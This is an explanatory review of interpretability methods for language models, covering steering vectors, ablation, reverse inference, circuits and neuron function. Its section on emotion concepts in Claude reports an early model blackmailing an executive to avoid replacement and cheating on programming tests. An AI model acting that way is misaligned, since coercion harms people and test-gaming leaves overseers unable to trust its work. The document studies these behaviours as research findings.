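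On its own, X has a standard deviation of √(5² + 0.5²) = 5.02, so its effect size is 1/5.02, or about 0.2. Y's is about −0.2. Subtracting Y from X cancels the shared variation. The difference has a contrast of 2 and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so its effect size is about 2.8. If the activations are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies 54% of inputs correctly using X alone and 92% using X − Y. With 100 inputs per condition, X's t-statistic is only 1.4, so a localizer that ranks single units would probably discard both X and Y.

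The idea of testing patterns instead of single locations comes from brain imaging. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, found that each category of picture produced a distinct pattern of response on the underside of the brain. They could still identify the category a person was looking at after excluding the regions that responded to it most. Patterns within regions that responded most to a single category also distinguished all the categories.

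Such a pattern shows that information is present, but it can fit conflicting accounts of how the brain organizes it. Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained an artificial network on six categories of photographs from an earlier imaging study. Pattern analyses of one layer gave results consistent with both Haxby and colleagues' findings and those of a 2002 study that contradicted them.

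### Difference-of-means directions

In language models, the simplest pattern to test is the *difference-of-means direction*. This is the list of contrasts of all the units in a layer, treated as one vector:

v = m₁ − m₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the layer's average activations in the target and control conditions, with one number per unit. To measure how strongly a new input shows the pattern, researchers multiply each unit's activation by its contrast and add the results. For X and Y, v is (1, −1), so the score is X − Y.

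The direction v consists of the contrasts for individual components, so it has the same problems with controls and averages. For the invented network with components A to E, v is (0, 3, 0, −2, 0.5). It gives A and C no weight, although the answer depends on both.

A difference-of-means direction also doesn't account for how units vary together. If Y had the same average in both conditions, v would be (1, 0) and the score would be X alone, with an effect size of 0.2. Subtracting Y would still cancel the variation X and Y share and raise the effect size to 1.4. A probe trained to separate the conditions could learn this subtraction.

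Units with large activations can dominate the direction because it uses plain contrasts rather than t-statistics. Khan, Ather and colleagues (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026) seem to have met this problem in two small Qwen models. They built a direction for each of eight emotions by taking the average activations on texts labelled with that emotion and subtracting the average for the other seven, so a unit that responds equally to all eight gets no weight. They then combined the eight directions into one that runs from negative to positive emotions, and compared it with the difference-of-means direction between positive and negative tweets.

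The two directions should be similar, but their cosine similarity was only 0.08 in the smaller model and 0.17 in the larger one. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In each model, one pattern accounted for over 99% of the variation in activations on neutral texts at the layer Khan and colleagues studied. When they removed this pattern from the emotion directions, the similarities rose to 0.72 and 0.66. The pattern may come from massive activations at the first token, since these affect the average over tokens more when a text is short.

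### What steering adds

*Steering* means adding a direction to a layer's output while the model processes new text, then observing how the model's output changes:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the layer's original output at a token and λ sets the strength. In the invented network, adding v with λ = 1 on control inputs raises B's average from 1 to 4, which changes the answer. It also changes D and E, but that doesn't affect the answer. So if steering works, something in the direction affects the output, but some units with large weights may not.

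Because steering manipulates the network, it can show that a direction is able to change behaviour, which recordings alone can't. But it doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, x − 10), where x is the activation along the direction, and x never exceeds 8 on ordinary text, so the unit is always inactive there. Adding 5 to x could activate the unit and change the model's answer, even though the unit plays no part in normal behaviour.

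Steering sometimes involves unusually large changes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that make a model perform a particular task, and these were much larger than the natural changes in activation. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, three of the comparison vectors had slightly larger effects of 0.61 to 0.67, and a random vector had an effect of 0.18.

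The same experiments changed which output label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match them. This is evidence that the vector did not simply recreate the state in which the models normally perform the task.

Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from steering. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that directions between emotions are "actively involved" in how a model generates emotional text. Three raters who did not know how the texts were produced agreed that steering shifted the tone as intended. But steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity, whereas a model can normally write an angry letter in complete sentences. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) more cautiously describes steering as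 identifying a "control handle". Researchers would need further evidence to show that the model itself uses the direction, such as evidence that the direction works on other kinds of input and combines as expected with the rest of the model's processing.

Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. Khan and colleagues removed their emotion directions from one layer's activations, then had the models classify tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.5 points, but it also changed the activations much less.

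When Khan and colleagues scaled down the emotion removal to match the size of the random one, the two models' performance on tweets fell by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than with the random removal. On film reviews, it fell by 0.7 and 0.6 points more, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. This is a strict test, because matching the sizes left roughly 60% of the smaller model's activation along the emotion directions in place, and roughly 80% of the larger model's. The tweet results therefore suggest that the models use something in these directions. It may not be specific to emotion, though, since the emotion directions together captured more than half of the direction between positive and negative tweets.

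### Steering in models of different sizes

The measured effect of steering also depends on where researchers add a direction and how much of it they add. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen built directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the average activations on ten neutral sentences from those on sentences about the concept. They added each direction while the model read neutral prompts such as "My favourite...is".

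At first they used the same multiplier and relative depth in every model and measured the probability of the concept's first token. Across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew steadily with model size. This could look like an ability that emerges in larger models.

But the same multiplier produces interventions of different sizes in different models. The length of the raw direction ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering nine models at similar strengths changed their activations by amounts ranging from 16 to 7,591. Differences in the overall geometry of the models' activations explained much of this range.

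Wu, Zhao and Chen set the length of the added vector to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's length to make the interventions comparable. They also replaced the first-token measure with a comparison between words for the concept and words for a control, such as Paris and Tokyo. A concept passed if its direction favoured its own words, the control's direction favoured the control's words, and random directions favoured neither.

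The effect still rose with steering strength and then fell, as stronger steering damaged the text, and it was largest about four fifths of the way through the model. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested them on the others. The table compares this with always steering two thirds of the way through the model, using a vector with the same norm as the residual stream. The effect is the average increase in the log-probability of the concept's words relative to the control's.

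| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, fixed choice | Concepts passing, held-out choice | Effect, held-out choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With the fixed choice, steering seems to work less well in the larger models. With the held-out choice, it worked in all 17 models tested, which ranged up to 72 billion parameters, and its effect was significantly positive in the larger ones. The effect grew by an estimated 0.31 with each doubling of model size, but this trend was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

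Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that the apparent growth with model size appeared only when all three flaws were present: raw units, the first-token measure, and a fixed layer and strength. Correcting any one of them made the trend non-significant. This is good evidence that the original trend is unreliable, but it isn't good evidence that size makes no difference. When only the measure was corrected, the estimated slope was 0.22, smaller than the 0.31 from the fully corrected method. The interval for the fully corrected slope accounts only for the choice of concepts, and the effects vary so much between models that a modest trend can't be detected with only five.

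The same study compared directions with single neurons. Forcing the most selective neuron for a concept to a chosen value made the output worse without introducing the concept. Applying a Paris direction at moderate strength changed a story about a woman looking out at her garden into one about a Parisian street with the Eiffel Tower. At a higher strength, the text collapsed into repetitions of "Parisian" and "Paris France". One reason may be that a neuron can add only multiples of its own fixed vector to the residual stream, while a difference-of-means direction combines the contributions of many neurons.

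### One direction and many inputs

A direction that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattering the user. They built each direction from the difference between a model's activations at answers that showed the behaviour and at answers that didn't. They then added the direction to the model's activations at several strengths and measured how much the model's preference for answers showing the behaviour changed.

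In several of the 40 sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they built the directions. Balancing the labels makes the difference between them cancel in the average, but doesn't stop the model from responding differently to them.

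The problem seems to depend more on the questions than on the model. Question sets that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B-Chat also tended to be easy in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (a rank correlation of 0.77). Directions that worked on the original questions usually also worked when the prompt included extra instructions, though less strongly on average.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a likely explanation using 36 similar sets and the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% depending on the set. It worked best when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the average direction.

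The average difference in activation can leave out most of what changes on any single question. For example, if the difference is (1, 3) for half of the questions and (1, −3) for the other half, the average is (1, 0). The model's response to the same change can also vary between inputs, as it does when two factors interact.

Braun and colleagues also used seven kinds of prompt to build directions from the same questions. Cosine similarities between the directions were as low as 0.07, yet they steered the model about equally well. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the one direction the model uses to represent a behaviour.

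### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) combines steering with recordings of the same directions during ordinary behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models, write short stories in which characters experience each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and identified a vector characteristic of each emotion.

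Stories about different emotions also differ in plot and vocabulary, so the researchers checked the vectors on other text. In a large and varied collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also wrote prompts that differed only in a number, so emotional vocabulary couldn't explain any difference in the vectors' activity. In one set, a user reports having taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

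The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by giving the model pairs drawn from 64 activities and recording which it preferred. Vectors for pleasant emotions were more active for the preferred activities, and adding such a vector while the model read about an activity made the model more likely to choose that activity.

In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had compromising information about the executive responsible. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and the "calm" vector lowered it. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector also raised it, but with a large amount the model revealed the information to the whole company, so it could no longer use the information as blackmail.

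Steering had a similar effect in programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model began discussing cheating in its written reasoning, and fell once the cheating solution passed the tests.

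Steering showed that the "desperate" vector can increase cheating, and the recordings showed that it is active when the model cheats without intervention. Either result alone would be weaker evidence, because the vector's activity could be a mere by-product of failure, and steering could work in a way that never occurs naturally. A more direct test of whether the model relies on the vector would hold its activity at the usual level during repeated failures and check whether the model cheated less often. Steering with "calm" is close to this test, but it adds a different vector rather than removing "desperate".

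Comparisons with other vectors help show that the effects are specific. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that adding an emotion vector raised a model's prediction of that emotion and, on average, lowered its predictions of competing ones. Neither random vectors of the same length nor vectors perpendicular to the emotion vector had this effect.

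Anthropic calls the representations "functional" because they influence the model's behaviour, and the evidence supports this use of the word. The evidence doesn't establish that the model feels anything, as Anthropic acknowledges, or that the vectors represent only the model's own state. The "desperate" vector was also active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet.

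## Naming a component's function

People who call a component a "language unit" or a "theory-of-mind neuron" usually mean that it has a particular job, not just that it influences the model's behaviour. They also expect the name to fit in contexts that nobody has tested.

Biologists use the word "function" fairly strictly. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* defines it as behaviour or other action that helps an animal survive and reproduce, which excludes mere side effects. The nearest counterpart in a language model is probably what a component contributes to the training goal, which is mostly to predict ordinary text. Very little ordinary text looks like the stories or sums in a localizer, so a component's function is unlikely to match the localizer task exactly.

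### Reasoning from activity to a process

Suppose a researcher has named some units "arithmetic units", sees that they are active while a model reads a poem, and concludes that the model is doing arithmetic. This is *reverse inference*. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) found it throughout brain research. In one study, a part of the brain associated with reward was more active in rats suckling pups than in rats given cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

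Other processes may activate the same area, so the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty. Poldrack argues that activity can still be evidence, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how much:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

For example, suppose a process occurs on 10% of inputs, and a component is active on 80% of those inputs and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 inputs, 100 involve the process, and the component is active on 80 of them. It is also active on 180 of the other 900. So when the component is active, the probability that the process is occurring is 80/260, or about 31%. This is three times the original 10%, but the process is still more likely to be absent than present.

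This table gives the probability for other values. The component is always active in 80% of the cases in which the process occurs.

| How often the process occurs | Active in 20% of other cases | Active in 2% of other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 31% | 82% |
| 1% | 4% | 29% |

The top row corresponds to a contrast with equal numbers of target and control inputs. A component that seems to be quite a reliable indicator of a process in such an experiment can be a poor one in ordinary text, where most processes are much rarer. It could be even less reliable if it is active more often on ordinary text than on the control inputs.

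Poldrack estimated these rates for Broca's area, a classic language area, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons about language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8%). If the probability of language processing is 50% beforehand, activity in the area raises it to 69%. If it is 10%, activity raises it only to 20%. Smaller regions were more selective. Activity in a cube 4 mm wide multiplied the odds of language processing by 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a cube 40 mm wide.

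Researchers can easily measure how often a component of a language model is active across millions of tokens, but it is much harder to tell when the model is carrying out a given process, such as arithmetic. They can label texts that contain sums, but the model may recall "2 + 2 = 4" without calculating it, and it may do arithmetic to work out someone's age in a text with no visible sum. Activation rates based on these labels would then reflect the content of the text, which may differ from what the model is doing with it.

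Poldrack still considers reverse inference useful for suggesting hypotheses, and it becomes stronger when there is independent evidence that the process is likely, such as a pattern in people's response times. Similarly, activity in Anthropic's "desperate" vector would by itself be weak evidence that the model is about to cheat, because the vector is also active when the model reads about someone else's desperation. The evidence is stronger if the model has also just failed a test several times.

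### Using the same recordings to compare theories

*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) describes a more modest use of the same data, called *forward inference*. Suppose one theory holds that two conditions involve different processes, and another that they involve the same process to different degrees. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, this favours the first theory, even if nobody knows what any of the active regions does.

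One example is memory for words that people have studied. Sometimes people remember seeing a word, and sometimes they just know that they saw it. These could be two kinds of memory, or remembered words could have left a stronger trace. Henson and colleagues found that the posterior cingulate, near the back of the brain, was more active for words people remembered seeing, while an area in the right frontal lobe was more active for words they just knew they had seen.

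Henson requires a significant interaction between area and condition. Showing that each area passes a significance test in a different condition isn't enough, because an area may fail a test only because its signal is noisy. Even with a significant interaction, a single process could explain the activity in both areas if a stronger memory raised activity in one and lowered it in the other. He therefore also requires activity in both areas to change in the same direction from baseline in at least one of the conditions. The two areas met this requirement because both were more active for studied words than for new ones.

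This seemed to favour two kinds of memory, but in a later experiment the frontal area was most active when people were unsure of their answer, whether the word was old or new. A single kind of memory, with extra checking in doubtful cases, could produce the same pattern. So forward inference can favour one theory over another, but a third theory may also explain the data.

It also assumes that activity in each area rises or falls steadily with the process. This assumption often fails in language models. Suppose two neurons respond to the numbers 5, 18 and 35. One neuron's activation rises with the number, and the other's peaks at 18. Both respond more to 18 than to 5, but only the first responds more to 35 than to 18. With 5 as the baseline, this pattern meets Henson's requirements, even though the conditions differ only in the size of the number.

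### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Ablation provides evidence that recordings can't, but even perfect ablations may suggest the wrong function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a device that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor without noise and remove any one of them.

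Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, removing any of 1,560 others kept all three from starting, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of them. Jonas and Kording write that it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use.

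A general-purpose part can matter to only one game. Suppose a transistor passes the carry into the highest digit of a sum, and of three games, only Donkey Kong adds numbers large enough to need that carry during startup. Removing the transistor stops Donkey Kong and leaves the other two intact. If we describe the transistor as passing the carry into the highest digit, we can predict which other programs will fail without it, which we couldn't do if we described it as running Donkey Kong.

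The recordings were misleading too. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five they examined was directly related to brightness. The pattern probably arose because activity and brightness both changed between stages of the game.

A language model may be more specialized than this chip, because its knowledge of chess or French is in its weights. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the computer's memory, so there is no reason for any transistor to be specific to the game. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalizing from the chip to the brain. But their experiment shows that a part can be necessary for only one of the tasks tested without having that task as its function.

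The same kind of evidence sometimes leads to the right name. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has damaged with a hammer. She selects the few whose only problem is with the picture, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. Producing the picture really is the card's job. Her method works because "showing a picture" matches a division in the machine, and "running Donkey Kong" doesn't. (She still doesn't know how the card works.)

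Researchers usually can't tell in advance which tasks match the way a language model divides work among its components. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors from a microprocessor would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Researchers can easily give a language model similarly narrow tasks.

### Double dissociation

Suppose removing a set of neurons lowers accuracy by 20 points on task A and by 5 points on task B. The neurons may be specific to task A, or task A may be easier to disrupt. Finding a second set of neurons whose removal harms task B more than task A helps to distinguish these explanations, because this would not happen if task A were always easier to disrupt. The opposite effects of removing the two sets are called a *double dissociation*.

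In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models. They estimated each neuron's effect on the loss by multiplying its activation by the gradient, using 32 sentences in each language. They then set the highest-scoring neurons for one language to zero and measured the increase in loss on 12 other sentences in each language.

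Removing the Chinese neurons from Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss on one Chinese sentence by an average of 10.7 per token, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 44,000. On an English sentence, the loss rose by only 0.5 per token and the probability fell by a factor of 1.6.

In all 17 models, removing the Chinese neurons harmed performance on Chinese significantly more than on English. But removing the English neurons harmed performance on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. The table shows how much more loss increased on the intended language than on the other for four of the models.

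| Model | Chinese neurons removed | English neurons removed | Sum | Full double dissociation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.7 | 6.5 | yes |
| Gemma-2-27B | +7.1 | +0.3 | 7.4 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 | no |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 | no |

The sum is the interaction between the neurons removed and the language tested, and it was significantly positive in all 17 models. It can be positive without a full double dissociation if one language is easier to disrupt. For example, suppose removing either set of neurons from Llama-3.1-70B raises the loss on Chinese by 6.5 more than the loss on English, and also raises the loss on the set's own language by a further 2.3. The two results would then be 6.5 + 2.3 = 8.8 and 2.3 − 6.5 = −4.2, as in the table. So the English neurons may be related to English even in models where removing them raises the loss on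 Chinese more.

Wu, Zhao and Chen repeated the experiment in nine of the models, but ranked the neurons by the difference in their activation between the languages, which is much closer to an ordinary contrast. They report that the asymmetry between Chinese and English reversed. But with this ranking, the result was significant in seven models for each language, so the asymmetry seems to have disappeared rather than reversed.

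This result is rather encouraging for contrasts. The two effects were each significant in seven of nine models, so both must have been significant in at least five. If all the effects were in the expected direction, ranking by activation produced a full double dissociation in at least five of nine models, compared with five of 17 when ranking by estimated effect on the loss. However, the test sets were small, and the result may depend on setting the neurons to zero, as the result for the English neurons did in the earlier experiment on Llama-3.1-8B.

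Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't establish a component's function. If only Donkey Kong needs one transistor and only Space Invaders needs another, the two games are doubly dissociated, but neither transistor is specialized for a game. Henson mentions a related criticism, that looking only for dissociations can divide processes further but can never show that two tasks share a process.

### Whether tasks share a circuit

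Researchers can look for processes that two tasks share by comparing the circuits a model uses for each. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task when researchers disable everything outside it. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were "formal", meaning they mostly require correct language (for example, choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"). The other five were "functional", such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

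For each task, the researchers estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLP blocks affects the answer. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The other connections carried activations from an altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet", whose correct answer was different.

The table gives the medians of two measures used to compare the circuits. *Overlap* is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. *Cross-task performance* is the share of the model's performance on one task that the other task's circuit preserves.

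| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap between circuits gives little evidence of a common network for formal tasks. But formal circuits perform better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and a cluster analysis completely separated the two groups of tasks.

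These results are compatible because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. The 20 shared connections might account for most of the performance on both tasks or almost none of it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle therefore consider cross-task performance a valid measure of similarity, and it seems closer to what people mean by a shared function. But a typical formal circuit preserves only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, so the evidence supports a partial similarity between the tasks rather than a single grammar network.

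Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks. This makes it hard to name a block's function from a circuit, since the block would appear whatever the task.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether smaller units solve this problem. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the most important 10% of units. They defined the task's circuit as the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual neurons. They estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

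Researchers measured how consistent and specific the circuits were. Consistency is the share of an example's important units that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is the extra accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit instead of another task's.

| Units | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (points, average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
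| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The heads and blocks that matter for one sum mostly matter for other sums too, but removing them damages unrelated tasks about as much as it damages addition. The neurons are much more specific to addition, but most of those that matter for one sum don't matter for most of the others. It would be reasonable to call the recurring neurons "addition neurons", but they make up only about 4% of the neurons that the method marks as important for a particular sum.

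The specificity result is fairly convincing because it compares damage to the same task, and averaging over tasks also allows for some circuits being more destructive to remove than others. In one exception, removing the neuron circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence about giving didn't affect accuracy on that task.

The consistency result is harder to interpret because a model may use different neurons for different sums, or the estimates for individual neurons may be noisy. The choice of method affects which units are in the circuit. When the units were heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

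### Theory of mind and pragmatics

Two tasks can also depend on the same units because they require the same ability. *On Emergent Social World Models* proposes this for theory of mind and *pragmatics*, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Recognizing irony, for example, often requires considering what the speaker believes.

Across 48 models, those that were better at theory of mind also tended to be better at pragmatics (a correlation of 0.68), which fits this idea. Accuracy on theory of mind predicted accuracy on pragmatics better than two general language tests did. But more capable models tend to do better at most things, and two language tests can't measure every other ability that the tasks share.

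Removing the theory-of-mind units from 20 models lowered performance on pragmatics at least as much as performance on theory of mind itself. The estimated loss on pragmatics was 0.30 (95% credible interval 0.20 to 0.39), only 0.07 more than the loss from removing the same number of unresponsive units. It was also not credibly larger than the loss on the general language tests (estimated difference 0.17, interval −0.07 to 0.41).

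The units seem to matter for both tasks, but their function may not be social, since removing units of this kind also impaired object tracking. The localizer with stories about what speakers intend to communicate should have been the most relevant to pragmatics. Removing the units it identified didn't do reliably more harm than removing unresponsive ones, which also counts against the social interpretation.

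A stronger test would include a control task that is as difficult as the pragmatic questions and requires as much tracking of people and objects, but no reasoning about people's beliefs. If removing the units harmed theory of mind and pragmatics much more than this task, "social" would be a reasonable name. Removing units can have very unspecific effects, as Jamaa and colleagues found when they removed arithmetic units.

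### How many jobs a neuron has

A component may also have no single function to name. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons and using the same neuron in many combinations. This causes little confusion if the concepts rarely occur together.

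If most neurons have several unrelated functions, naming them from contrasts is risky. Suppose a neuron has three unrelated functions that are equally common, one of which is arithmetic. A contrast between hard and easy sums could identify it as an arithmetic neuron, and the result would hold up on new sums. But on ordinary text, the name would be wrong two thirds of the time that the neuron is active. Researchers who think most neurons are like this often use *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that translate a model's activations into a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They then try to name the features instead of the neurons.

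Two recent studies challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

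If Cammarata is right, naming individual neurons is a realistic goal, but ordinary contrasts are a poor way to do it because they combine positive and negative activations. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on a tenth of the target inputs, where it has one function, −4 on another tenth, where it has a different function, and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0 because the activations cancel. Taking absolute values gives an average of 0.8 but doesn't separate the two functions. Separate contrasts for positive and negative activations would be better. Researchers would still have to check each neuron they select, because if 10% of neurons have several functions, a list of the top 1% could in principle consist entirely of them.

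Shone and Dunlap's finding is about what a neuron adds to the residual stream, while a contrast measures what makes the neuron respond. Their "John" neuron, for example, responds to unrelated kinds of text but adds the same name in each. If most neurons are like this, a contrast can help find a neuron, but researchers should name it for what it adds. The words "at once" in their finding also leave open that a neuron contributes different concepts in different texts. A researcher would have to examine such a neuron's contribution in many kinds of text before naming it.

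Other evidence suggests that neurons are no worse than features for some purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more MLP neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Each neuron could still serve several functions.

Li and Subramani also repeated their experiment on Gemma-2-2B with autoencoder features instead of neurons. If neurons vary so much between examples mainly because they mix concepts, features should be much more consistent. The features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, and about equally specific. This is a preliminary result from one model, and it may reflect the limits of current autoencoders as much as how little neurons mix concepts.

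Even if each neuron had only one function, this would not directly help most of the localizer studies, because the units they select are coordinates of the residual stream. Each coordinate is a sum of contributions from many neurons, so it could reflect thousands of functions.
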